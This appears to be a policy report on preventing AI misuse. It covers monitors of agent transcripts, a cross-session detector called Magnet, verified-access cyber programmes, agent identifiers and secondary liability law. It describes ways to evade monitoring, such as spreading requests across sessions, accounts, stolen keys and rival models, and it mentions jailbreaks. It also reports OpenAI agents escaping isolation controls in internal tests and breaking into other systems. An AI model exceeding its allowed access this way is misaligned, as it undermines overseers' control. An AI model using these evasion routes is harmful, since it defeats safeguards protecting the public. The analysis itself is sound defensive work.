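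Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The content monitor also reads the user's messages, and it often raised the alarm at the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment, which was scored as early. Once the researchers adjusted for this, its timing was comparable to that of the action monitor with the same view. For five of the monitors, counting alarms up to four messages before the window as timely raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points.

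An early alarm also matters less if the company asks the user a question instead of blocking them. The benchmark treats every alarm as a block, so it probably understates the value of monitors that trigger questions.

In other respects the results overstate how well the monitors would work in practice. A limit of 10% is far too loose for live traffic, because it would allow a monitor to interrupt one honest task in ten. Anthropic's weapons classifiers, by comparison, flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The researchers also chose the thresholds for timing on the same transcripts they scored. When they chose the thresholds on separate transcripts instead, the timely share on split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average for the monitors that ran on Gemma.

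The transcripts are artificial. Gemma wrote the agents' side and simulated the results of every tool, and nobody adapted an attack to a particular monitor. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, marked where the harm began in the split tasks. In a check of 40 transcripts, two models agreed on the exact message where it began only 67.5% of the time. Small differences in timing between monitors therefore mean little, but uncertainty in the labels can hardly explain why a monitor that catches 96% of harmful tasks catches only 17% in time.

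### Adding up what one user has obtained

All these monitors start afresh with each conversation. A user who returns the next day looks like a new user unless the company keeps a record that connects the two sessions.

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, keeps a record of what each user has obtained. Experts first list the components that an attack requires. For phishing, these might include a login form, an email template and instructions for hosting a web page. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's side of the conversation and marks which components it supplied. The result is a string of ones and zeros, *v<sub>j</sub>* for session *j*. Magnet combines the strings with a logical "or":

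$$V=v_1\lor v_2\lor\dots\lor v_n$$

A component gets a one in *V* if it appeared in any session, however long ago. Magnet flags the user once *V* contains a fixed share of the components of any one attack. If the share is three-quarters and an attack has four components, Magnet flags a user who obtained two in March as soon as they obtain a third in May. Asking for the same component again doesn't change *V*, and neither does a harmless session.

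Magnet is designed to ignore what users say about their purpose. Isak and Dressman argue that users can easily type a false purpose, while the components they have received are on record. The extortionist's file about official contracts supports this argument.

Magnet was tested on 336 user histories against two alternatives. One assessed each session separately, and the other selected the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and assessed them together. The published rates fit an even split of 168 harmful and 168 harmless histories, so the following counts assume that split.

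| Detector | Harmful histories caught | Harmless histories wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 of 168 (44.6%) | 3 of 168 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 121 of 168 (72.0%) | 7 of 168 |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 (75.0%) | 6 of 168 |

Looking across sessions clearly helped, since both detectors that did so caught over 60% more of the harmful histories. Magnet's lead over the other one is five histories, which could easily be luck. A separate test, in which the histories were filled with repeated material to crowd out signs of misuse, is better evidence for Magnet's design than the main comparison. The share of attacks caught fell from 59% to 43% for the detector that kept 20 messages, and from 73% to 66% for Magnet.

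Six false alarms is a rate of 3.6%, which is high when nearly every real user is innocent. The harmless histories came from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, so they probably include few of the people who would be hardest for Magnet to classify. For example, a freelance web developer may build a login form for one client, write a marketing email for another and set up hosting for a third. A consultant who runs phishing drills for employers needs every component on the list. Because Magnet keeps every component on record and doesn't take purpose into account, customers like these would look more suspicious every year. Letting old components expire would reduce these false alarms, but attackers could then avoid detection by spreading their work over a longer period.

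Isak and Dressman acknowledge several other limits. They tested only two kinds of harm, phishing and a home-made incendiary weapon, and assumed that an attacker would keep to one account and not try to adapt. Magnet can recognise only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components, a weakness it shares with lists of dangerous experiments in biology.

### What monitoring costs honest users

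A monitor that follows whole tasks reads much more than one that checks single requests, and a detector like Magnet has to keep some information about every user, though nearly all of them are innocent. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism and are especially concerned about cases where an agent refuses. In some of their transcripts, the agent refuses at the point where it would otherwise have committed to something harmful. Most of the models they tested as action monitors still flagged 28–48% of these transcripts.

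A flag on a request the agent refused is a false alarm if the monitor's purpose is to stop the agent, because the agent did nothing wrong. But if the purpose is to find dangerous users, someone who asks for help with a crime is still worth knowing about, even when the agent refuses. The company should decide which purpose a monitor serves before counting its errors, and it should probably send refused requests to a slower review and leave the session running.

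Anthropic's biology cases show how much a company can learn about people who may have done nothing wrong. In one, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated further, partly because the work was to take place at a military institute, and shared its findings with government authorities and other AI companies. In another, a researcher was designing new molecules from animal venoms, with the stated aim of finding painkillers. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names and countries because identifying them could put them in danger.

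The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These users had evaded Anthropic's ban on access from their countries, so they had less claim to privacy than a customer in good standing. But the search still exposed many harmless projects to find a few that worried the reviewers, and the same would happen with any other group of users.

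Some customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests or the answers. Hospitals and law firms may want this to protect confidential information, but according to Anthropic, the platform behind the chikungunya application used such a service to hide its content. Without stored conversations, an investigator can't go back and see how a series of requests fits together. Anthropic now considers some retention necessary for its most powerful biology tools.

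Magnet needs only the ones and zeros from past sessions, so a company could delete the conversations and keep the list of components. The list would reveal much less than a transcript if it leaked or if police demanded it, but nobody could check it. A developer wrongly flagged for a login form from two years ago would have no conversation to show a reviewer. Keeping the passage that led to each mark, for a limited time, seems a better balance because it preserves evidence for an appeal without archiving everything else.

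### Several accounts and several companies

The link between a user and an account is often weak. The Iranian malware developer worked through free accounts in 16 single-user organisations. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. A company that added up what each account obtained would have split the developer's activity across 16 records and attributed some of the activist's activity to innocent firms.

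Resellers cause the opposite error. One account in Anthropic's biology cases belonged to a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A detector that combined those sessions would attribute everything the customers obtained to one user, and might flag a combination that no single customer had.

Even a perfect record at one company would cover only part of an operation that also uses other models. The dating-app operators used Claude for the conversations, another company's model for suggesting replies and a third for pictures. The chikungunya platform sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. A builder of surveillance software for Mali's intelligence service used Claude only to write the system, which then ran on local models that no AI company can watch or switch off.

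One reply is that companies could pool their signals. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by things harder to replace than a username, such as a payment card, a device or a network address. Companies could compare these without exchanging conversations. Some sharing already works. By following up public reports and information from private sharing partnerships, Anthropic found many accounts belonging to North Korean operatives, who had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences. A tip from investigators of the Wagner mercenary group led it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic also told other AI companies what it had learned about the dating apps and the chikungunya platform.

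This sharing has mostly followed an investigation, and it hasn't kept determined users out for long. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May 2026 and passed on its findings, but the operator returned within days and was soon developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Faster sharing might have helped, but automatic sharing would also spread mistakes quickly. If one company wrongly flagged a web developer, the developer could lose access to every major agent within hours. It is therefore safer for each company to treat shared signals as a reason to check its own records than to use them as a common blacklist. Shared signals are least useful against stolen keys, because the card, device and network address on file may all belong to the victim.

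## Verified access to stronger capabilities

A monitor can detect a network scan but not whether a contract permits it. AI companies have begun to ask for such information in advance. After a security specialist proves who they are and what they do, the company's safeguards block less of their work. The Frontier Model Forum calls this access control, and uses the term to cover who can use a model, which capabilities they can use, and how the model can interact with outside systems.

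### One model with different safeguards

A provider can loosen safeguards for verified users without building a second model. Many of the safeguards are programs separate from the model, so the provider can set them differently for each account. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, an approved developer selects the looser setting in each request, and any request without it gets the standard safeguards.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues for using context in this way to decide dual-use requests. It also proposes using the model's internals to sort requests into categories, because a monitor less capable than the model may misjudge what it reads.

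GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists five current safeguards: access control, filtering the training data, further training to make a model refuse, monitoring, and evaluations before release. There is little evidence on how well any of them works in everyday use, and Bengio and colleagues found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their entry requirements at length, but without saying how many applicants they refuse or how many approved users turn out to be criminals.

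### OpenAI's Daybreak

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to verify more information about themselves. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

An individual needs a paid plan and must pass a government ID check and further identity checks, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains. Since 1 October they have also needed a physical security key, a small device that proves its holder is present at sign-in. Organisations apply separately, using an OpenAI form on which they identify themselves and say how they plan to use the access. Their answers become part of the contract.

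Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The more capable GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Every organisation with Red can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval and accepts requests only from approved network addresses.

Approved users still face some safeguards. According to OpenAI's help page on Daybreak, the system may block or slow a request that looks offensive or ambiguous, or send it to a fallback model, and the model itself may still refuse. A user who thinks the system blocked a clearly defensive request by mistake can contact support. Someone who fails the identity check can try again if the system allows it, but support staff can't overturn the result or explain the checks behind it.

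### Anthropic's restricted release and its three tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, as Goldstein describes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company instead gave the model to a small group of organisations for cyber defence, under the name Project Glasswing. The main check was therefore Anthropic's choice of partners. Anthropic also had a programme for verified security users, but it covered only weaker models, so a firm outside the group couldn't use it to apply for Mythos.

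In October Anthropic opened newer Mythos models to verified users and divided the programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these terms as of early December. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to break into a system.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
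| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity, business registration, description of the work | Also a record of security testing and background checks on staff | Also authority to test such systems |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

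All three tiers include the same models and differ in which requests the safeguards allow. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose, among other things. The safeguards for biology are the same in every tier.

Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data, and people review the automated flags. Some organisations with an exemption can use the programme for internal work without retention. If Anthropic refuses an application, the applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. According to a letter Anthropic (2026) sent in September, an approved user whose legitimate work is blocked can fill in a form to have staff review the block. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

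The members of Project Glasswing are moving to Specialized Access and don't need new approval for current models. Anthropic reviews all other applicants for that tier together with the US government.

### The pause on general release

Verified access protects the public only if the safeguards hold for unverified users. Otherwise, an intruder can persuade the ordinary version of a model to write exploits without applying for verified access.

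This weakness led to a public dispute in June 2026, when the Trump administration kept Anthropic's Claude Fable offline over a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #173*, argued that Anthropic could not fix the problem as the government demanded, because a model that is good at writing secure code must also understand how insecure code fails. The company could stop blocking similar requests, or it could broadly remove the model's ability to code. Verified access avoids part of this dilemma because a company can block more requests from the public while still allowing them from approved defenders, but it doesn't stop the jailbreak.

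On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The company wants safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause depends on the quality of the filters rather than anything a customer can prove, so members of the public have no individual decision to appeal. Models already on sale stay available, and a pause on general release doesn't by itself rule out a restricted release like Mythos Preview's.

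The pause is a reasonable response to weak filters, but it may not protect against misuse for long. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced the pause, also explained a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Amodei has said that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a rival releases a similar model with weaker filters in the spring, Anthropic's pause will have delayed misuse by a few months at most.

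### What one penetration tester can prove

Suppose a hospital hires a six-person security firm to try to break into its patient records. One of the firm's penetration testers finds a flaw in a hospital server and wants an agent to write an exploit for it. She can offer the AI company three kinds of proof that her request is legitimate.

| Proof | Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
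|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Passport and a live selfie | She is a real person with this name | Whether she works in security |
| Affiliation | Company registration, work email, professional certificate | She works for a firm that tests networks | Whose network she is about to attack |
| Purpose | The hospital's signed permission, confirmed by telephone | The hospital agreed to a test of these machines this week | What she does with the exploit afterwards |

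Proof of a user's identity is useful mainly after something has gone wrong, because the company can recognise her if she returns under another email address and the police can find her. Proof of affiliation makes it more likely that she has an honest reason to ask, but a firm's approval may not identify the employee who typed a request. The analyst Avivah Litan made this point to IT Brew (2025) about an early OpenAI scheme that verified organisations rather than each user.

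Purpose is the most informative of the three and the hardest to check. The hospital's permission ties the request to a fact the tester doesn't control, as the chip distributor's call to the factory did. But even genuine permission covers only one job, and the same exploit will probably work at any other hospital that runs the same software.

Both companies check identity and affiliation much more thoroughly than purpose. OpenAI tells Daybreak users to work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Neither company's published procedure includes contacting each system's owner, so both rely largely on the customer's word that a particular test is permitted.

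Contacting every network's owner would be slow and awkward. A busy security firm may test dozens of networks a year, and a hospital may not want an AI company to know that its patient records are exposed. The AI company could contact owners only for the most dangerous work, where a mistake matters more than a day's delay.

Anthropic restricts how the tester's firm can pass on its access. Red Team Access covers work on the firm's own systems, so the firm needs a second approval to test the hospital's. Under the usual arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and give the hospital only finished work that they have reviewed. This rule addresses a problem that chip resale also creates, because a customer who could prompt the model through the firm would have access without being checked.

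### Refused defenders and small firms

Verification will turn away some honest people. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people want help writing exploits, and 100 of them plan to break into someone else's network. A check that admits 90% of the honest applicants and 10% of the intruders lets in 8,910 honest applicants and 10 intruders. It refuses 990 honest applicants and 90 intruders, or 11 honest applicants for every intruder.

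How good that result is depends on whether the alternative is a ban, which would refuse all 9,900 defenders, or open access, which would admit all 100 intruders. The check also makes a later alarm less likely to be correct. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of intruders and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users. If everyone had access, about nine in ten alarms would be correct. Among people who passed the check, only about half would be, because so few intruders remain. A company should therefore be slower to suspend a verified user over a single alarm.

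Small firms probably account for more than their share of the 990. Anthropic lets a firm qualify for Red Team Access with one strong credential in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without one needs all of the following:

- business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
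- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The firm in Leeds could meet these conditions if it is established, but a new firm has to wait. A tester who works alone and applies as an individual can get only Defense Access, which covers confirming that a flaw is real but not developing attack tools. Daybreak is also unavailable in some places.

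Anthropic acknowledges that it expects to decline some eligible applications by mistake. Its main reply is that refused applicants can still use the generally available models to review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. An organisation that qualifies for a lower tier gets access to that tier while Anthropic considers the rest of its application. Both measures help, but they help less with penetration testing, which the refused firm sells.

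OpenAI has already removed access from some individual Blue accounts it had approved, while correcting a technical error in its verification. It apologised and asked the users to apply again under current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. The company has a plausible reason to keep its checks secret, since explaining them would also help people with forged documents. But an honest applicant who doesn't know why a check failed can't correct the mistake. Letting applicants appeal to a person who can see the evidence and overturn the result would help honest applicants without making the checks public.

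### Stolen accounts, lent accounts and clean records

Verification makes an account more valuable to thieves, so it needs stronger protection. The private code inside a physical security key can't be copied, so a criminal in another country who steals a password still can't sign in. OpenAI also makes people who have lost their sign-in methods wait 48 hours to recover an account, which gives the owner time to notice an impostor.

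Companies also have to protect the API keys that programs use. For Defense Access, Anthropic limits these keys to seven days and will stop allowing them on 15 December. Under the seven-day rule, the French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys would have had to keep stealing new ones.

Verification doesn't prevent the tester from lending her access. She can sign in with her own key and let a friend use the keyboard, or run the friend's requests herself. Anthropic limits the damage by capping the number of users in its higher tiers and restricting access to the team named in the application. But only monitoring after access is granted can reveal that an approved user has started doing someone else's work.

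People with clean records are harder to screen out. Anthropic requires firms in its two higher tiers to attest that they run background checks, but a first-time offender will pass such a check, as the two Turo renters did. Professional certificates don't help either, because they measure skill, and a dishonest tester may be very skilled.

Verification probably deters a penetration tester better than it deterred the New Orleans attacker, who died in his attack. She has a career to lose and knows that the company has her name and, usually, a record of her requests. Verification is a weaker deterrent for someone who expects never to be caught or plans to stop after one large theft.

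### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models run outside any provider's checks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that access controls therefore fail once capable models are widely available. It adds that restricted models can leak and that other developers can build their own versions.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI replies that the restrictions give defenders time. It describes the present as a "defender's window", in which security teams can use strong models to find and repair flaws before attackers have equivalent tools. This argument is convincing only if defenders use the time. Six months of exclusive access helps a bank that repairs its systems in a week, but not a hospital that is still running its old servers when the six months end. Wrongly refusing a defender also does more harm during this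 window, because it uses up the time that the restriction was supposed to provide.

Another response is to control who can download a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts open release for most models, but suggests that developers give the riskiest ones only to researchers with verified credentials, as UK Biobank does with health data. The comparison is imperfect because UK Biobank's rules mainly protect the people in the data, while the danger of a leaked model is that every later user gets its full capability. The paper also describes letting researchers work with a model without holding its weights. This is safer, but it removes much of what makes an open model useful, such as the freedom to run it privately.

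Companies that host open models could also check their customers. Large models need expensive chips, so many people rent access from a host. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for wider risk-based customer checks as part of a plan to involve more of the technology industry in preventing misuse. Such checks would work against customers of cooperative hosts but not against a criminal group with its own chips. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's parliamentary report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in current regulation.

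### Governments and the developers themselves

Customer checks rely on the people who run them being trustworthy with the capability. In an October version of its programme page, Anthropic says it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose what they receive. It also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access.

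Government testing teams can still apply, and the US government helps review applicants for Specialized Access. Anthropic would find it hard to refuse a government that helps choose its other customers and kept one of its models offline in June. An outside body that could examine government use would be a better safeguard than the company's caution.

A developer's own staff don't go through its verified access programme for customers. OpenAI reported that, during internal tests with reduced safeguards, its agents escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this wasn't misuse, but an employee who wanted to do harm would have been working with the same reduced safeguards. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating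 AI* that rules must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases.

Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who have access similar to an employee's. It will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. The evaluators are more useful against misuse than the waiting period because they may see what staff do with a model. The waiting period covers only one kind of internal use, and both measures are voluntary.

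### Identifiers for agents

Verified access identifies a user to the AI company, but the hospital in Leeds sees only incoming traffic. An agent identifier would let the hospital trace that traffic to an accountable person. Some legal scholars want governments to require agents to be registered and identified, much as they require number plates on cars.

A typical design would work as follows.

1. An issuer, such as an AI company or a public registry, checks the tester's identity.
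2. It gives her agent a digital certificate with a number and keeps a private record that links the number to her.
3. The agent signs its requests with a secret code that matches the certificate.
4. The hospital's computers verify the signature, which shows that the issuer vouched for this agent.
5. If the agent causes harm, the hospital reports the number. The issuer can then cancel the certificate and, when the law requires it, name the tester.

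The certificate could also state what the tester has allowed the agent to do, such as scanning 40 named machines until Friday. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of research, describes identity and delegation as the part of a system that ties an agent's restrictions to whoever it acts for. It treats enforcing those restrictions on tools and data as separate tasks. If a certificate lists 40 machines, other software therefore has to block the agent from scanning a forty-first.

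The identifier would make the tester easier to find if she later attacked a second hospital with the same agent, and might discourage her from trying. It would be much less useful against an intruder who runs an agent without one. Websites could refuse unidentified agents, but they would first have to recognise them as agents, and an agent that operates an ordinary browser can look like a person.

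Identifiers also create a privacy problem. If an agent shows every website the same number, the sites can combine their records and learn what its user reads, buys and asks about. An issuer could reduce this by giving the agent a different number for each site and keeping the link between them private. Thieves and police would then have reason to seek the issuer's records.

A valid identifier doesn't show what the user intends, whether the account has been stolen, or whether the agent is still following its user's instructions. If someone plants a command in a web page and the tester's agent obeys it, the hospital's records will point to the tester, who did nothing wrong.

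## The legal duties of those who supply general-purpose tools

If a penetration tester takes an exploit that an agent wrote for one hospital and uses it to rob another, she is the criminal, but the second hospital may prefer to sue the AI company, which has more money and is easier to find. Lawyers call responsibility for someone else's wrong "secondary liability." Exporters face a demanding version, since export law treats sellers who deliberately avoid learning the facts as if they knew them. American courts have asked much less of companies that sell ordinary products and services to the general public.

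### Video recorders, file sharing and internet connections

American courts developed their tests for general-purpose tools largely in copyright cases. Universal, a film studio, sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. A lower court found Sony liable because it considered infringement the recorder's major or most conspicuous use. In 1984 the Supreme Court reversed, because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. Sony's general knowledge that some buyers would copy illegally was not enough to make it liable.

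This test protects more than benign capabilities, because a product only needs to be capable of substantial lawful uses to pass. A network scanner would pass even if intruders ran most of the scans.

In *Grokster* (2005) the Court held that a jury could find companies liable for distributing file-sharing software, even though the software also had lawful uses. Liability depended on the companies' intent, which they had shown by promoting the software as a way to infringe copyright. They had courted users of an earlier infringing service and earned more as people used the software more. They had also declined to filter out infringing files, though the Court said that this failure alone would not have been enough.

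The latest case concerned Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony's music company and other copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices reporting illegal music sharing on particular connections. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered the damages recalculated but agreed that Cox was liable for continuing to serve known infringers.

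In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Seven held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) notes that the decision seems to reject an older standard, under which a provider was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

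Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but thought this rule far too narrow. She pointed out that it would protect a provider that sells a connection to a customer who admits that another company cut him off for years of piracy. She would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted infringement. Under that approach, a court may find that a supplier intended a crime if the supplier was substantially certain it would follow. In her view, Cox was still not liable because each notice identified a connection and not the person using it.

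An AI company usually knows more about its customers than Cox did. It may have a customer's passport details and the text of every request, so Sotomayor's approach would leave it more exposed to liability. The majority's rule would protect it better, but the majority was interpreting copyright law, and a hospital suing over a break-in would rely on other law.

### Knowing and substantial assistance

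The leading case on aiding and abetting outside copyright is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that the companies had let the group recruit and raise money on their platforms, and that their algorithms had recommended its videos.

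The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It accepted that the companies knew they were playing some role in Islamic State's activities, but it required conscious and culpable participation in the attack itself. Under this test, weaker evidence of knowledge requires stronger evidence of assistance, and vice versa. The family had little evidence of either. Nobody alleged that the gunman had planned the attack on the platforms or that the companies had given the group special treatment. The family mostly complained that the companies had failed to act, but it could not identify any duty to cut off customers who use a communications service for crime.

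An agent can give much more direct help than a video platform. Anthropic estimates that Claude did most of the tactical work in the Chinese espionage campaign, and each break-in had an identifiable victim. A court might easily find such assistance substantial. It would be much harder to prove that Anthropic knew about the misuse, because the operators had lied about who they were and what they were doing.

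In ruling for the platforms, the Court also noted that they had apparently not screened content carefully before users posted it. What a company learns from monitoring could later become evidence against it, so a cautious lawyer might advise monitoring less, but the greater legal danger is in collecting alarms and ignoring them. A company that discovers an intruder and closes the account is plainly not trying to help the intruder succeed.

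The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principles to guns in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). A federal law bars most suits against gunmakers over crimes committed with their products, but it has an exception for companies that knowingly break gun-sale laws or help others break them. Mexico argued that seven American manufacturers fell within the exception because they supplied dealers who sold to drug cartels. The Court had little doubt that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. It still ruled against Mexico, which hadn't identified specific illegal sales or shown that the manufacturers, which supplied dealers through independent distributors, treated criminal dealers differently from honest ones.

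Justice Kagan wrote that manufacturers don't become accomplices merely by failing to make independent shops obey the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). Justice Jackson added that Mexico was really objecting to practices that legislatures and voters had declined to ban (Howe, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*, 2025). A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), criticises the decision for adding to the gun industry's already extensive protection. It argues that companies have no incentive to reduce harm to others when the harmful activity is profitable, and that liability can create one.

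Lower courts have since applied the test strictly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed claims that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had aided the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. It relied on the D.C. Circuit's statement (2026) that general knowledge that help is reaching a terrorist organisation is not enough. The plaintiffs in that appeal had alleged much more than routine business, accusing medical suppliers of paying cash bribes to a militia that controlled Iraq's health ministry and of giving it extra goods off the books to sell. An AI company that quietly exempted a profitable customer from its usual checks would be closer to those alleged facts than to the facts in Twitter's case.

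### Rented vehicles

Some American states made the owner of a vehicle pay for harm caused by anyone who drove it with permission. In 2005, Congress ended this for rental companies with the Graves Amendment, under which they aren't liable merely because they own the vehicle. The protection doesn't cover a company's own negligence or criminal wrongdoing, so a clerk who gives the keys to an obviously drunk customer can still expose the company to a claim of negligent entrustment. Such a claim depends on what the clerk knew or had reason to know about that customer.

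The New Orleans attacker passed Turo's checks, so a victim claiming negligence would have to identify a further check that a careful company would have made and that would have revealed the danger. Turo is harder to hold liable as an owner because it doesn't own the vehicles, but victims could still bring claims over how it runs its service.

The best-known rulings against Turo are about airports. In 2021 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an order against Turo over users who handed over cars at Boston's Logan Airport without permission. Turo relied on a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, but the court decided that this law did not cover Turo's own part in arranging the rentals. The court also decided that the airport authority was likely to prove that Turo had aided its users' trespassing. The authority had told Turo about the problem, and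 the trespassing took place at one named airport. Turo had no comparable information about the New Orleans attacker.

### Britain's offence of supplying hacking tools

British criminal law can apply to a supplier who does not intend any misuse. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, makes it an offence to supply an "article", which can be a program or data, believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime. It is also an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending someone to use it that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

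The word "likely" worried security professionals because anyone who publishes a good scanner can expect some criminals to download it. Guidance for prosecutors addresses part of this concern. Under it, they should consider whether the article was developed solely for crime, whether it is on general sale through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully. These factors protect ordinary scanners only through prosecutors' discretion, whereas the American rule in *Sony* can end a case outright.

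Adam Mudd's case shows the kind of supplier the offence covers. As a teenager he created Titanium Stresser, a service that flooded websites with traffic until they stopped working. Customers used it for about 1.7 million attacks. He pleaded guilty to several offences, including supplying an article for computer misuse, and in 2017 a court sentenced him to two years in a young offender institution, later reduced to 21 months. Stress testing can be a legitimate service to sell to a website's owner, but not to people who attack other people's sites.

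It is uncertain how far section 3A covers an agent that runs on the provider's computers. An exploit that the agent writes and sends to a customer looks like an article, because it is a program, but a scan that the agent carries out itself looks more like a service.

### One provider, three states of knowledge

Suppose a company sells 50,000 customers an agent that inventories networks and writes exploits. It knows from published threat reports that a few of them probably break into other people's networks, but it doesn't know which ones. Under *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, this general knowledge would almost certainly not make the company an accomplice. The agent's many lawful uses would also protect the company if a court borrowed the *Sony* test. In Britain, prosecutors would struggle to show that the company believed any particular exploit was likely to be used for crime.

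Suppose a hospital sends the company logs showing that one account is attacking its network, and the company leaves the account running for a week. The company knows the account, the victim and the crime, and its own agent carries out each step. Under the majority's approach in *Cox*, continuing to serve a known offender isn't enough for liability, but that approach might not apply outside copyright. The hospital has a better chance under *Taamneh* because the assistance is direct and the company's knowledge is specific. A court could infer from the week's delay that the company was willing for the attack to succeed, or it could find that the delay was only carelessness by a slow support desk.

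The hospital could then argue negligence, comparing the company to a clerk who rents a car to a drunk. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a related California suit, in which a woman alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous and that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. If courts accept such claims, a warning about one account could create a duty to act even when the company is not an accomplice. In Britain, what happened in the week after the hospital's warning would also be strong evidence of belief, at least if the agent supplied the customer with new exploits in that time.

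If the company instead advertises its agent as a way into "any network, no permission needed", having lawful customers will protect it much less. The advertisement is the kind of encouragement that the Court found in *Grokster*, and in Britain it would be evidence of intention. A victim elsewhere would still have to connect the company to an actual break-in, since aiding and abetting requires a completed wrong, but the British offence requires no break-in because supplying the article is itself the crime.

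A company's legal position changes most when the company receives a credible warning about a named account. Companies should provide a channel for such warnings and have staff read them quickly. This may improve a small company's legal position more than a better classifier would.

### Duties that apply before any crime

Legislators have begun to impose duties on AI developers that apply whether or not a particular user commits a crime. Several of these duties were in force in December 2026.

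| Law | Who it covers | Main duty | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
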